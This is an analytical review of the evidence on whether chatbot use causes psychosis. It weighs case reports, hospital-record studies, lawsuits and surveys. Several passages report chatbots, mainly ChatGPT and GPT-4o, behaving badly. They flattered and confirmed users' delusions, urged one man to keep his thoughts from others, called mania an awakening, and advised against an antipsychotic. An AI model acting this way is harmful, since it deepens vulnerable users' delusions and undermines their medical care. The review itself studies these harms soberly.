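The man was finishing a master's degree and had used ChatGPT for everyday tasks. About three months before he entered hospital, he uploaded some 200 pages of his diary and asked for a psychological assessment. "It felt as though it knew me," he later told the Danish newspaper *Weekendavisen*. He began writing to ChatGPT far more, and over about four weeks he developed an elaborate set of beliefs. He thought he belonged to a secret resistance movement rooted in a force as old as the universe, which he and ChatGPT called "the Herd". When the United States announced new tariffs that April, he became convinced that he could protect Europe from them by predicting the stock market.

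Throughout the log, ChatGPT encouraged him and never raised a concern about his state of mind. It connected his thoughts with events in the news and urged him to keep those thoughts from people who did not understand him.

His family first noticed a marked change eight weeks before he entered hospital. On a trip together he was elated, talked more and slept less than usual, and worried about the state of the world. He saw a psychologist a few times and seemed to improve slightly, then worsened again. He felt that something big was about to happen on the stock market and spent two days wandering the grounds of the Danish parliament, until the security service asked him to leave. He compared himself to Winston Churchill and contacted several politicians, who he thought were calling on him through the media. His family then took him to a psychiatric emergency department.

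He agreed to go into a closed ward, but once there he walked into other patients' rooms at night and threw water at a doctor. Staff detained him and injected him with a sedative against his will. He calmed down over the next few days and left on the fifth day against his doctors' advice. He said later that he had still been psychotic and had known what to say to get out. The doctors had prescribed olanzapine, an antipsychotic, but he never took it.

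Three weeks after he left, an outpatient team found no delusions, and he understood that he had been psychotic. At three months he had graduated and was applying for jobs, though he felt fragile and doubted himself. At seven months he had no symptoms and a full-time job.

The man had told emergency staff that some of his ideas had developed while he was writing to ChatGPT, but nobody asked more. About six months after leaving hospital, he read an article in *Weekendavisen* about American cases of chatbot delusions, which said that the newspaper had looked for Danish cases and found none. He contacted the journalist, and his psychiatrist read the chat log only after that. The doctors had been undecided between an acute psychosis with shifting symptoms and mania, but they concluded from the grandiosity in the log that he had had a manic episode with psychotic symptoms.

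### Did ChatGPT bring on his mania?

The man is sure that he would not have fallen ill without ChatGPT. His doctors agree, but accept that nobody can know what would have happened. One test of their view is whether a first manic episode that merely coincided with heavy chatbot use would have looked any different.

The order of events gives their view some support, because he uploaded the diary roughly a month before his family noticed anything. If mania had driven the chatbot use, the two should have begun closer together. But relatives tend to miss the first mild signs. Asking a chatbot to analyse 200 pages of his diary might have been an early sign, or a stressed student's reasonable attempt to understand himself. The diary could help to settle this, because it records his thinking before the intense conversations began, but the case report does not describe its contents. It is also unclear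 from the report whether he or ChatGPT first came up with the Herd.

The most unusual evidence is his smartwatch record, which showed that he generally slept about eight hours a night. That is surprising in someone with mania. He also had friends, a girlfriend and a close family. If the record is right, ChatGPT probably did not make him ill by keeping him awake or cutting him off from people, and any effect must have come mostly from the conversations themselves. But he could still have had several short nights, and his family remembered him sleeping less on the trip, when the change began. Comparing the nightly readings with the dates in the log would show whether short nights came before the first grandiose messages.

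His doctors looked for other causes and found none. A neurological examination, blood tests and a heart trace were normal, and he reported no drug use beyond a little alcohol. The doctors do not list a drug screen among their tests, so the only evidence that he took no drugs is what he and his family said. The results also do not rule out bipolar disorder, the main rival explanation, because no test can detect it. Bipolar disorder often begins with a first episode of mania or depression in the late teens or twenties.

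He was also under severe stress. Besides the thesis, a close relative was dying, both his parents had just learned that they were seriously ill, and a foot injury had stopped him from exercising. The report describes this as merely a stressful time in the life of a high-functioning person, which I think understates it. Under the stress-vulnerability model, that much stress could bring on a first psychotic episode by itself.

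His recovery is only limited evidence about what caused the episode. He kept writing to ChatGPT in hospital, and it kept confirming his beliefs, yet his symptoms eased. This is some evidence that ChatGPT's replies weren't sustaining the mania, although by his own account he was still psychotic when he left. The delusions disappeared over the next three weeks, and the report doesn't say whether he was still using ChatGPT by then. He recovered without antipsychotics, so medication can't explain the improvement here. But manic episodes also end without treatment, usually within months, and finishing his degree removed one of his main sources of stress. Seven months is also too short to rule out bipolar disorder, since people can go for years between a first and a second episode.

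The man's certainty about the cause is weak evidence, because he contacted the journalist after reading about people who blamed ChatGPT for similar delusions. His remark in the emergency department shows he had made some connection earlier, and the log does not depend on his memory.

Østergaard's involvement is another reason for caution, because he had expected a case like this for years and may have judged the evidence too generously. One of the hypothetical patients he described in 2023 emailed Al Gore a plan to save the planet, and the real patient contacted politicians about saving Europe. People with mania were writing to politicians about saving the world long before chatbots existed, so this striking resemblance may not be due to the chatbot. In the study of the Welsh revival, a second psychiatrist who did not know the hypothesis checked the diagnoses. A similar check of the Danish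 log would make the case stronger.

The log makes it very likely that ChatGPT shaped the man's beliefs and made him more confident in them. It is much less certain that ChatGPT brought on the mania. The timing and the sleep record make that plausible, but his age and the stress he was under would be enough to explain a first episode.

### The woman who looked for her brother

*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old American medical professional who had never been psychotic or manic. Unlike the Danish student, she had earlier diagnoses of depression, generalised anxiety disorder and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). She was taking the antidepressant venlafaxine and the stimulant methylphenidate, both of which can occasionally bring on mania or psychosis.

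The patient first used ChatGPT (GPT-4o) after 36 hours without sleep while on call. Her brother, a software engineer, had died three years earlier. Along with more ordinary questions, she asked whether he had left behind an AI version of himself that she was meant to find. Over another sleepless night, she gave ChatGPT more details about him and told it to use "magical realism energy". It warned her that it could not replace him and that no one could download his whole consciousness. But it also listed traces he had left online and told her that "digital resurrection tools" were "emerging in real life". As she became more convinced, it told her that she was not crazy and was "at the edge of something".

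A few hours later she entered a psychiatric hospital. She was agitated and talking fast, and she believed that ChatGPT was testing her and that she could communicate with her brother. Her doctors stopped the stimulant, reduced the antidepressant and tried three antipsychotics. The delusions disappeared, and she went home after seven days.

Pierre and colleagues read her chat logs and conclude that ChatGPT clearly helped the delusions form and was not only their subject. That seems right, but the logs show that she brought the central idea to the conversation herself. Her case also provides little evidence about sustained use, because she had used ChatGPT for perhaps two nights, both times without enough sleep, whereas the Danish student talked to it for weeks before he fell ill.

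#### What her second episode shows

Three months later she became psychotic again. She had resumed using ChatGPT for something like therapy and for long talks about a man she liked, and now called it Alfred, after Batman's butler. She slept too little while travelling by air, and again came to believe she was in contact with her brother. She also thought ChatGPT was taking over her phone. She returned to hospital, restarted an antipsychotic and went home after three days.

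Several possible causes came back together before her relapse, whereas the Nepalese man's two psychotic episodes, nine years apart, had an obvious link because both happened at meditation retreats. Her outpatient psychiatrist had stopped the antipsychotic and restarted both the antidepressant and the stimulant, and then she lost sleep. In *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk*, a review of published reports, Abesadze, Fernandes and Rubin (2026) summarise the relapse as a recurrence with continued AI use after she stopped her medication, without mentioning the flight or the stimulant.

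The second episode is the most informative about the role of flattery. By then ChatGPT was running GPT-5, which the patient found "much harder to manipulate", and Pierre and colleagues say that her new delusions arose largely without its encouragement. She could therefore develop much the same delusion when the chatbot was not agreeing with her. They take this as support for the view that the chatbot's role may have been coincidental.

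ChatGPT may still have contributed to the first episode. A first episode can make later ones easier to trigger, and the belief about her brother was already familiar to her. But lost sleep fits the timing of both episodes better than chatbot use does, since she seems to have been using ChatGPT for some time before the flight without becoming psychotic. The relapse also makes an underlying disorder more likely. Her doctors had raised the possibility of bipolar disorder after the first episode, and she described a long-standing tendency to magical thinking.

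### A year of late-night conversations

Treuer and Incze report the case of a 30-year-old software developer with no psychiatric history, although her mother had been treated for depression. About a year before she sought help, she began talking to a chatbot about her marriage. Over several months, her use grew to several hours a day, often late at night, while she spoke less and less to her husband.

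She found the chatbot more understanding than he was. Eventually its replies seemed so close to what she wanted to hear from him that she decided he was secretly writing them. Later she felt that the chatbot knew her thoughts before she typed them and that someone was watching her. Her doctors gave her antipsychotics, helped her sleep, reduced her chatbot use, explained how chatbots work and offered psychotherapy. The symptoms faded over some weeks.

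This delusion seems to have formed differently from the Danish student's. Nothing in the account suggests that the chatbot told her that her husband was behind it. She inferred this from how well its replies suited her, so an ordinary warm reply may have been enough, without the chatbot agreeing with a strange idea. Treuer and Incze do not mention reading the conversations, so it is hard to be sure.

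The American woman developed psychosis even though she worked with software and, unlike most of the patients in the early internet cases, understood the technology well, in her case language models.

Reverse causation is harder to dismiss here than in the Danish case. The woman was looking after a two-year-old who was often ill, was about to return to a demanding job and was sleeping badly. Her year of growing withdrawal and worry could be the effect of a chatbot on an unhappy marriage. It could equally be a prodrome, in which she turned to the chatbot because she was already becoming ill. Treuer and Incze raise this possibility and say the case can't establish a cause.

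### Patients with a clearer explanation

In several other reports, a chatbot was prominent but another cause was at least as likely. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes a man with no psychiatric diagnosis and no known family history. His conversation with ChatGPT began after he had taken about ten grams of dried psilocybin mushrooms and a liquid preparation of psilocybin, along with ketamine, cocaine and alcohol. He then slept for about five hours in six nights. ChatGPT told him that his brain was "finally unboxed" and that what looked like mania was an awakening. Judged only by his medical record and the transcript, he would look much like the Danish student.

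Shah and Morrin had the full transcript of that conversation, which shows that ChatGPT made his care harder. It advised against olanzapine, and he refused the drug in the emergency department, citing the chatbot. It also gave some sensible advice, telling him to sleep and not to leave his job without a plan. His case is a reason for caution about blank psychiatric records, because the most likely cause of his illness emerged only through questions about what he had taken.

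*Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who arrived at hospital with a cold, a mild fever, fluctuating confusion and total insomnia. She heard the voices of ancestors and politicians. Her parents had found thousands of messages to a chatbot, going back three months. The chatbot had told her that a boy returned her feelings and suggested that she had supernatural powers. She later said she used to stay up for five hours at night talking to it. But she had previously had anxiety, depressive symptoms and suicidal thoughts, and had a family history of mood disorder. She also had a probable viral illness and regularly drank caffeinated energy drinks. Extensive tests found no physical disease that explained the psychosis.

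Her manic symptoms cleared within three weeks, but about two months after she first came to hospital she became depressed, and doctors diagnosed bipolar disorder. If Aquilina had stopped following her at three weeks, the case would have looked like a short reaction to a passing exposure. The Danish student stayed well for seven months, which is more reassuring, but a longer follow-up could still reveal a lasting disorder.

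Palaniyappan and Krishnadas report that the 19-year-old who called his chatbot Noah began using it heavily only after doctors had diagnosed his psychosis. A doctor who met him later without knowing his history might easily have thought that the heavy use came first.

Caldwell and Ho (2025), in *Machine Madness*, describe a 41-year-old man who thought unseen forces were targeting him because of his work with AI. He had been working longer and longer hours with AI tools and hardly sleeping. He had previously had a drug-induced psychosis and was using cannabis, testosterone and growth hormone. He left the emergency department the next day, so it is unknown whether he recovered. Abesadze and colleagues summarise a report on three autistic males aged 14, 17 and 30 who deteriorated during intensive chatbot use. Outcomes included mania with psychotic features, severe depression and a suicide.

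### The cases compared

The seven individual patients differ most in what else could have made them ill.

| Patient | Earlier psychiatric history | Other possible causes | What came first | Chat log | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish man, 20s | None; none in family | Severe stress; typical age for a first manic episode | Intense use, by about a month | Psychiatrist read all of it | Well and working at seven months |
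| American woman, 26 | Depression, anxiety, ADHD | Lost sleep, stimulant, antidepressant, bereavement | Lost sleep, then chatbot use, then delusions | Doctors read it | Relapse at three months, then recovery |
| Software developer, 30 | None; mother had depression | Stress, lost sleep, marital conflict | Chatbot use, by months, unless the use was part of a prodrome | No reading described | Recovery over weeks |
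| British man, 30s | None; none known in family | Heavy drug use, almost no sleep | Drugs | Doctors read one full conversation | Recovery over about two months |
| Girl, 13 | Anxiety, depressive symptoms; mood disorder in family | Viral illness, insomnia, caffeine | Earlier symptoms, then chatbot use, then mania | Parents found it; report describes parts | Later depression; bipolar disorder |
| Man, 19 | Social anxiety | Psychosis already present | Psychosis | No reading described | Partial improvement over three months |
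| Man, 41 | Drug-induced psychosis, anxiety | Cannabis, hormones, lost sleep | Unclear | No reading described | Unknown; left hospital next day |

Only three of the seven had no psychiatric history of their own, and one of them had taken a large quantity of drugs. The other two were the Danish student and the software developer. Lost sleep is recorded for the student and most of the others, so the developer's smartwatch record is especially valuable, and it is frustrating that the family's memory contradicts it.

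### Reasoning from recovery

When doctors suspect that a drug has caused a symptom, they often stop the drug to see whether the symptom fades. This test is convincing if they change nothing else and the symptom would otherwise have lasted. These cases meet neither condition. Most of the patients received medication at about the same time as they lost or reduced their access to the chatbot, and a psychiatric ward also provides regular sleep, company and distance from problems at home.

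Staff wrote "no ChatGPT" into the care plan of the man who had taken drugs. By then he had also stopped taking psychedelics, was sleeping properly and had started olanzapine. He kept improving after he later stopped the olanzapine, so it was probably not essential to the last part of his recovery, but we can't tell from this whether the ChatGPT ban was. By contrast, the Danish student took no antipsychotic and kept using the chatbot, at least while he was in hospital.

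A recovery would be more informative if the person stopped using the chatbot while at home, changed nothing else, took no medication and lost a firm delusion within days. Even that would be better evidence that the chatbot had sustained the delusion than that it had started it.

### Press accounts and lawsuits

Many of the best-known cases in people said to have no psychiatric history have been reported only in the press or in court papers. Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues retell the story of "Allyson", a 29-year-old mother who asked ChatGPT for marriage advice in March 2025 and came to believe in interdimensional guardians. Allan Brooks, the father who had asked about pi, had no earlier diagnosis either. During the three weeks he believed in his formula, he became anxious and paranoid, slept badly and lost his appetite. In most of these accounts, which may well be accurate, the psychiatric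 history comes from the person or their family, and no clinician has published an examination. A review of 36 press cases, which Abesadze and colleagues summarise, found harm after periods of use ranging from less than two days to several months.

Brooks is now suing OpenAI, and his case is listed in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a San Francisco Superior Court order bringing such suits together. A judge agreed in February to coordinate 12 cases and paused them until a trial judge was assigned (MLex, *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court*, 2026). The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT is unreasonably dangerous and harmed users by reinforcing delusions and endorsing suicidal thoughts (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and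 Hendrix, 2026) reports that lawyers were still adding cases in mid-October, and that eight state attorneys general had filed their own suits, which mention delusions among other harms. Two of the new private plaintiffs, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, say that ChatGPT caused them to become psychotic, but their lawyers' announcement (Tech Justice Law, 2026) does not say whether either had been ill before. All of these are allegations, and coordinating the cases doesn't decide whether they are true. A verdict against OpenAI wouldn't necessarily settle the medical question either, because under Californian law a company can be liable if its product was a substantial factor in the harm, even to someone who was already vulnerable.

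### What a single case can establish

A well-documented case can show that a sequence of events is possible. The Danish report is good evidence that a person with no psychiatric history can begin to use a chatbot intensively, develop delusions during the conversations, and enter hospital with mania a couple of months later. Cases can also show doctors what to ask about. The student mentioned ChatGPT in the emergency department, but nobody followed this up, and his chat log later turned out to matter for his diagnosis.

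A single case can sometimes identify a cause. A 60-year-old man with no psychiatric history became paranoid and began to hallucinate after replacing his table salt with sodium bromide, apparently on a chatbot's advice. PsyPost's *His psychosis was a mystery until doctors learned about ChatGPT's health advice* gives his blood bromide level as 1,700 milligrams per litre, more than 200 times the top of the normal range. It is hard to doubt that bromide made him ill, because doctors have long known that bromide poisoning causes psychosis, they could measure the bromide in his blood, and his symptoms subsided after he stopped taking it. The chatbot's role is less certain because his doctors never saw the conversation.

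No test can show that a chatbot caused a manic episode, and mania after weeks of chatbot use looks like mania after a bereavement or with no apparent cause. In June 2026, before the Danish report appeared, Augustin and colleagues wrote that no reported case had established that AI use caused a delusion, and that most cases lacked a structured psychiatric assessment or long follow-up. The Danish report addresses some of these objections but not the main one, because it can't show what would have happened to the man without ChatGPT.

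Case reports also can't show how often psychosis follows sustained chatbot use. Doctors don't write up the student who uploads his diary, talks to ChatGPT for two months and stays well. The Danish case came to light only because the patient happened to read a newspaper. Other patients may have had similar conversations that no doctor asked about, in which case such episodes are more common than they appear from the literature, though in some of them the timing will be a coincidence.

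Adding the reports together can give misleading totals. Abesadze and colleagues describe their review as an analysis of "35 clinical cases", but most of the 35 entries are papers rather than individual patients. They include opinion pieces, a survey of 1,004 students, a study of 36,070 users of a therapy app and an experiment from 2005. One patient can also look like several people after appearing in a newspaper, a lawsuit and a review of press reports.

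## Health records and clinicians' counts

Case reports are published because a doctor, a patient or a journalist found them striking. A search of a whole hospital's records is less selective because it starts from everyone who received care there. Researchers in Tennessee and Denmark have done such searches, and both found patients whose psychosis seemed to get worse with chatbot use. The Tennessee study is more useful here because it also reports whether the patients had previously been psychotic or received psychiatric treatment.

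### The Vanderbilt study

In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the records of Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville for notes containing AI-related keywords. The search covered 215,712 people who received mental health care there between December 2022, just after ChatGPT's launch, and April 2026. The researchers kept only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder. Two raters read those patients' notes and discarded accidental matches, which left 73 patients.

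The raters classified 28 patients as having "AI psychosis" because their notes described chatbot use that made the psychosis worse. Another 17 had used a chatbot for something neutral, such as finding recipes. The remaining 28 had delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use, though some may have used a chatbot without anyone writing it down.

| | "AI psychosis" | Neutral use | Delusions about AI, no recorded use |
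|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 28 | 17 | 28 |
| Median age | 27.5 | 29 | 36.5 |
| In a first psychotic episode | 17 (61%) | 3 (18%) | 8 (29%) |
| Had taken psychiatric medication | 25 (89%) | 16 (94%) | 24 (86%) |
| Had received outpatient treatment | 24 (86%) | 16 (94%) | 22 (79%) |
| Had been in a psychiatric hospital | 16 (57%) | 14 (82%) | 22 (79%) |

Most of the 17 patients in a first episode had a psychiatric history. Only three of all 28 patients had never taken psychiatric medication, so at least 14 of the 17 must have taken it. By the same reasoning, at least 13 of the 17 had been outpatients and at least five had been in a psychiatric hospital, presumably for something other than psychosis. The paper gives no dates for the medication, so doctors may have prescribed some of it for the episode itself. That is less likely for the hospital stays, which the paper lists as "prior". Most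 of the first-episode patients were therefore probably like the American woman who looked for her brother. She had never been psychotic but had been treated for depression and anxiety.

Among the 28 patients, the most common diagnosis was unspecified psychosis, which eight had. Seven had bipolar disorder with psychotic features, seven had schizophrenia and three had brief psychotic disorder. None had delusional disorder, which suggests that MacCabe's proposed name, "AI delusional disorder", fits the cases reported in the press better than those seen in a hospital. But many of these diagnoses may change, since doctors often use "unspecified" when it is too early to be more specific. The study reports no outcomes, so it is unknown how many of the 17 recovered fully and how many were in the first months of a lasting illness.

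### Three catalysts

The researchers also classified the chatbot's role in each of the 28 cases, using the four roles that Flathers and colleagues had proposed. They judged the chatbot to be an amplifier in 18 cases, the object of the delusion in six, a catalyst in three and a coauthor in none. The remaining case fitted none of the roles. An earlier version of the paper, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, concluded that AI "most often exacerbated an existing condition".

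That conclusion depends heavily on counting a chatbot as a catalyst only if the person was previously healthy. Because 25 of the 28 people had taken psychiatric medication, very few could have met that definition, regardless of how their psychosis began. The figure of three is therefore a poor estimate of how often chatbots precipitated a first episode.

The paper is more informative about people with no psychiatric history, because it reports that raters found three such cases in more than three years of notes. It doesn't describe these patients individually, though their ages, drug use, family history and length of chatbot use before their first symptoms would all matter.

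The absence of coauthors is surprising, because published chat logs contain many examples of chatbots adding to a delusion. ChatGPT and the Danish student, for instance, developed the story of the Herd together. A doctor's note is more likely to record that a patient talks to ChatGPT all night about a secret mission than who first suggested the mission. The raters had only the notes, so they may have classified many coauthors as amplifiers. Bergson and colleagues say future studies should include chat logs.

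The raters agreed on the role in 83.3% of cases, and a third researcher decided the rest. Two people assigning roles at random in the same proportions would have agreed about 47% of the time, so the raters were reading the notes in a similar way. But the researchers acknowledge that nobody has validated the four roles against a fuller clinical assessment. Two raters can agree on the wrong role if the same sentence in a note misleads them both.

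The "AI psychosis" group as a whole has a similar problem. The raters put patients in it because the notes suggested that a chatbot had made their psychosis worse, so the study can describe these patients but can't test whether the chatbot did.

### Why so many were in a first episode

Most importantly, first episodes were significantly more common in the "AI psychosis" group than in either of the other two. One explanation is that chatbots help bring on first episodes. If they do, we would expect many of the patients whose psychosis seemed linked to a chatbot to have no earlier history of psychosis.

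Julia Sheffield, a Vanderbilt psychologist and one of the researchers, offers a different explanation. She told Psychiatric News (*AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode*, 2026) that developing psychosis is "confusing and odd", and that people turn to AI because they are "hungry for answers". Someone who began hearing voices last week may ask a chatbot about them because, unlike someone who has had schizophrenia for ten years, they haven't yet heard a doctor's explanation. The symptoms would then come before the intense use, although the chatbot's answers could still make them worse.

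In UCSF Magazine's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?*, Karthik Sarma, a psychiatry resident at the University of California, San Francisco, similarly thinks heavy chatbot use may sometimes be an early sign of an episode rather than its cause. He compares it to the many showers one of his patients with bipolar disorder takes during manic episodes. He also considers it possible that a chatbot makes an episode worse or brings it forward. He thinks a chatbot is unlikely to trigger psychosis in someone with no underlying vulnerability, but says nobody knows for sure.

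The stress-vulnerability model somewhat supports Sheffield's explanation. People who have been psychotic before are among the most vulnerable, so a new trigger should cause many relapses as well as first episodes, but only 11 of the 28 cases were relapses. This is weak evidence because many people with a long-standing illness take antipsychotics, which protect against relapse, and they may also use chatbots less.

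Record-keeping habits could produce much of the difference even if chatbots had no effect. When a patient first arrives with psychosis, doctors want to know what has changed in recent months, and they are likely to write down that he has been talking to ChatGPT every night. They have less reason to ask a patient who has been coming to the clinic for 15 years. But that patient has had dozens of appointments at which to mention an everyday use of ChatGPT, such as getting a recipe, so the neutral group would tend to include more long-term patients. Age can't explain much of the difference between these two groups, because their median ages are close, but it could explain part of the difference from the patients with delusions about AI, who were nine years older.

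The study can't distinguish between these explanations, because it has no dates for the first mild symptoms or for the start of heavy chatbot use. It defines a first episode as the patient's first visit to psychiatric services with psychotic symptoms, and by then some patients may have been ill for a year.

The 61% is the share of patients with harmful chatbot use who were in a first episode of psychosis. Bergson and colleagues write that harmful use was "most common among patients experiencing their first episode", but that depends on the share of first-episode patients who had harmful use. We can't calculate that share because the paper doesn't give the number of first-episode patients Vanderbilt treated. If there were 1,000, the 17 with harmful use would be 1.7% of them. The claim is probably still right, because people in a first episode are usually a minority of those receiving treatment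 for psychosis.

### The GPT-4o cases and the 0.013%

Doctors recorded 24 of the 28 cases after May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model known for its sycophancy. Bergson and colleagues note the timing but say their study design can't show that GPT-4o was responsible.

The coincidence deserves little weight. About 57% of the study period came after the release, so we would expect about 16 of the 28 cases to fall there if they were spread evenly. Rapid growth in the number of people using chatbots over these years would push that number higher. Doctors also had more reason to mention chatbots in their notes once newspapers began writing about "AI psychosis" in 2025. ChatGPT appears by name in the records of only 15 cases, and some of those patients may have been using a different model, since OpenAI had moved ChatGPT to GPT-5 before the study period ended.

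The researchers estimate the prevalence of AI psychosis at 0.013%, which is 28 divided by 215,712. They say this "converges" with OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. But the two figures measure different things, so neither is evidence for the other. The first is the share of a hospital's mental health patients whose doctors recorded a problem at some point in more than three years, and the second is the share of all users whose messages looked worrying within a week. The second is also about five times the first.

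The 0.013% figure is also a poor estimate of risk. Most of the 215,712 patients came for conditions other than psychosis, and many may never have used a chatbot. The risk to a heavy user could be far higher, or it could be lower if the chatbot was incidental in most of the 28 cases.

### The Danish records

The Danish study is older and covered more notes, but it provides less evidence about first episodes. Sidse Godske Olsen, Christian Jon Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard searched the records of the public psychiatric services in the Central Denmark Region, which has about 1.4 million inhabitants. Between September 2022 and June 2025, these services treated 53,974 patients, whose records contained 10.7 million notes. The team searched for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 likely misspellings, such as "ChatGBT". Petrova (2026) reports in *AI and mental health* that they got the misspellings from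 ChatGPT.

The search found 181 notes about 126 patients. Olsen and Reinecke-Tellefsen each read all the notes and settled their disagreements by discussion. They judged that chatbot use might have harmed 38 patients. Delusions were the main problem for 11 of them, suicidal thoughts or self-harm for six, and an eating disorder for five. Fewer than five had mania or a related state. Another 32 patients had used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, for example to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely, and 20 had used them for practical tasks.

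The team counted a case as harm if the chatbot *potentially* contributed to the symptoms, even if it was only the object of a delusion. That rule would have included Torous's hypothetical patient, whose schizophrenia was developing anyway. Privacy rules prevented the team from describing individual cases, so readers can't tell whether any of the 11 patients with delusions had previously been well. The study is reasonable evidence that doctors in an ordinary psychiatric service see patients whose delusions involve chatbots, but it provides almost no evidence about whether chatbots precipitate psychosis.

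Østergaard told Aarhus University's *New research* that the 38 cases were only "the tip of the iceberg", because the team could find only what staff had written down. He is surely right that they missed cases. In a group with a median age of 27, only about one patient in 430 had a note mentioning a chatbot, and actual use must have been much more common. Scientific American's *1 in 3 psychologists say their patients use AI* reports a 2026 survey of more than 1,200 American psychologists in which 77% said their patients were using AI.

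But the notes also leave out harmless use, and probably more of it than harmful use. A doctor who learns that a chatbot has confirmed a patient's delusions will usually write that down, whereas a patient who asks ChatGPT for help with a job application may never mention it. So although 38 of the 126 patients had possible harms, we can't conclude that chatbots harm 30% of the patients who use them. Nor can we estimate from the notes how many patients have been harmed in total, or what share of users they represent.

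Mentions of chatbots became more frequent over the study period. Østergaard thinks part of the increase came from greater awareness among staff. The same would be true of any later rise, so more notes about chatbots and psychosis wouldn't show that more people were becoming psychotic.

Even when a patient mentions a chatbot, the note may be of little use. A keyword search might have found the Danish student's remark to emergency staff, but not the diary, the weeks of conversation or the sleep record.

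### What clinicians report seeing

Clinicians' accounts differ widely. Torous expected a wave of patients when he began reading about "AI psychosis", but in April 2026 he told the Harvard Gazette that it had never come, and that emergency departments and outpatient clinics were seeing something very different from what the press described. Taylor, who treats psychosis at the University of Michigan, said in the university's *AI and psychosis* that he had heard of cases triggered by a chatbot but had not yet treated one.

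Other clinicians have seen several such patients. In January 2026 the *New York Times* published the mostly negative experiences of more than 100 therapists and psychiatrists. According to *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026), a psychologist at Vanderbilt described seven patients in one year whose delusions had escalated after long conversations with AI. Some had no history of mental illness. A forensic psychiatrist in California had evaluated about 30 people accused of violent felonies in the previous year, and thought chatbots had intensified the delusions of two of them before the crimes. Both had developed messianic beliefs.

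These accounts may overlap, so adding up their cases could count some patients twice. A healthcare worker the *Times* heard about is almost certainly the woman in the report by Pierre and colleagues. The Vanderbilt psychologist's seven patients may be among the 28 in the hospital's records. If so, one clinician saw a quarter of the cases found in a system with more than 200,000 patients, which would suggest that many other clinicians there weren't asking about chatbots.

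Torous's observation is good evidence against a very large effect, but much weaker evidence against a small one. If chatbots had doubled the number of first episodes, psychiatrists would have noticed, whether or not they asked about AI. If chatbots caused an extra 5%, a clinic that normally sees 100 first episodes a year would see 105, but its numbers vary by more than that from year to year by chance.

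Torous also says that people are not coming to hospital blaming AI for their psychosis. We would expect this even if AI sometimes did cause psychosis, because people in the middle of a delusion rarely think of it as an illness.

In a small survey in January and February 2026, the Society of Digital Psychiatry asked its members whether they had treated patients whose "beliefs or symptoms were influenced by interactions with AI or chatbots". Of the 93 who answered, 31 said yes. But JMIR Publications' *The Society of Digital Psychiatry AI Psychosis Survey Results* describes these 31 as having encountered, directly or through a close colleague, someone who used AI for mental health purposes, which is a much more ordinary experience. Even the original question would cover a patient whose anxiety improved after talking to a chatbot, so we can't tell from the result how many members had seen a delusion.

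About 62% of the members thought the idea of "AI psychosis" was misleading but concerning, 20% found it simply concerning, and fewer than 9% thought it was overblown. People who join a society for digital psychiatry are probably more interested in the subject than most clinicians.

### Asking every patient

To get better figures, clinicians would need to ask every new patient about chatbots in the same way. Sheffield recommends asking people how much they use AI and how they use it, and checking again regularly. If clinics did this, their notes would depend less on which doctors thought to ask.

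Two projects may improve on the existing studies. Morrin's *Use of artificial intelligence chatbots among South London and Maudsley service users* outlines a search of anonymised records from a large London mental health service, including a review of patients with psychosis to see whether chatbot use appears linked to the start or worsening of their symptoms. Like earlier searches, it will miss whatever clinicians did not write down. Sarma's group in San Francisco is inviting psychiatric patients to share their chatbot conversations, which the researchers will compare with what they know about each patient's mental health. Dated conversations could show whether heavy use began before the first symptoms, at least for patients who agree to share them.

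Neither project, as described, includes people who stayed well. Di Forti and colleagues' study of cannabis had such a group, and researchers could copy its design. They would ask everyone who arrives at a clinic with a first episode of psychosis how much they had used chatbots before their symptoms began, and ask people of similar age from the same area the same questions. They would also need to ask about sleep, drugs and earlier psychiatric treatment. With enough participants, they could separately analyze the patients who had never had any psychiatric diagnosis or treatment, a group that may have numbered only three at Vanderbilt.

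## Surveys, company figures and the number expected by chance

Hospital records leave out people who never saw a psychiatrist. Surveys and chatbot companies' data include them, so they can show how many ordinary users have experiences that resemble delusions. But among a billion users, many would become psychotic even without chatbots, so these sources can't show whether chatbots are adding to that number.

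### A survey of young Americans

*Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences* (Buck and Maheux, 2026) reports a July 2025 survey of 1,003 Americans aged 18 to 25, recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The researchers dropped those who had skipped too many questions or failed an attention check, which left 952. Everyone filled in a 21-item questionnaire about mild psychotic symptoms and how distressing they were. The 267 people (28%) who scored 20 or more formed the "elevated risk" group, and the other 685 the "low risk" group. Far fewer than 28% of young adults ever develop a psychotic disorder. A high score means only that a clinician who examined the person would be more likely to find a real risk.

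People who had used a chatbot had about the same average symptom score as people who never had (13.9 and 13.1). Among the 846 users, though, those with more symptoms used chatbots more often. In the elevated-risk group, 22.0% used one several times a day, compared with 9.9% of the low-risk group, and 18.0% started at least six conversations on a typical day, compared with 9.5%. The elevated-risk group was also more likely to regard a chatbot as a therapist (46.5%, compared with 22.0%) or a friend (50.6%, compared with 28.9%).

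The groups did not clearly differ in session length, although the paper's abstract lists it as a difference. A typical session lasted more than half an hour for 13.3% of the elevated-risk users and 10.4% of the others, a gap that chance could easily produce. Many people in the case reports talked to a chatbot for hours at a stretch, but the survey's comparison puts 40-minute and all-night sessions in the same category.

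### What healthy users agreed with

Buck and Maheux also wrote 16 statements about AI, based on the most common kinds of delusion. Some describe a possible delusion about AI, such as the belief that it is trying to control the user's behaviour. Others describe a use of AI that might reinforce a delusion the person already has. Participants rated each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and the researchers counted a 4 or 5 as agreement. The table gives results for eight of the statements, which have been shortened.

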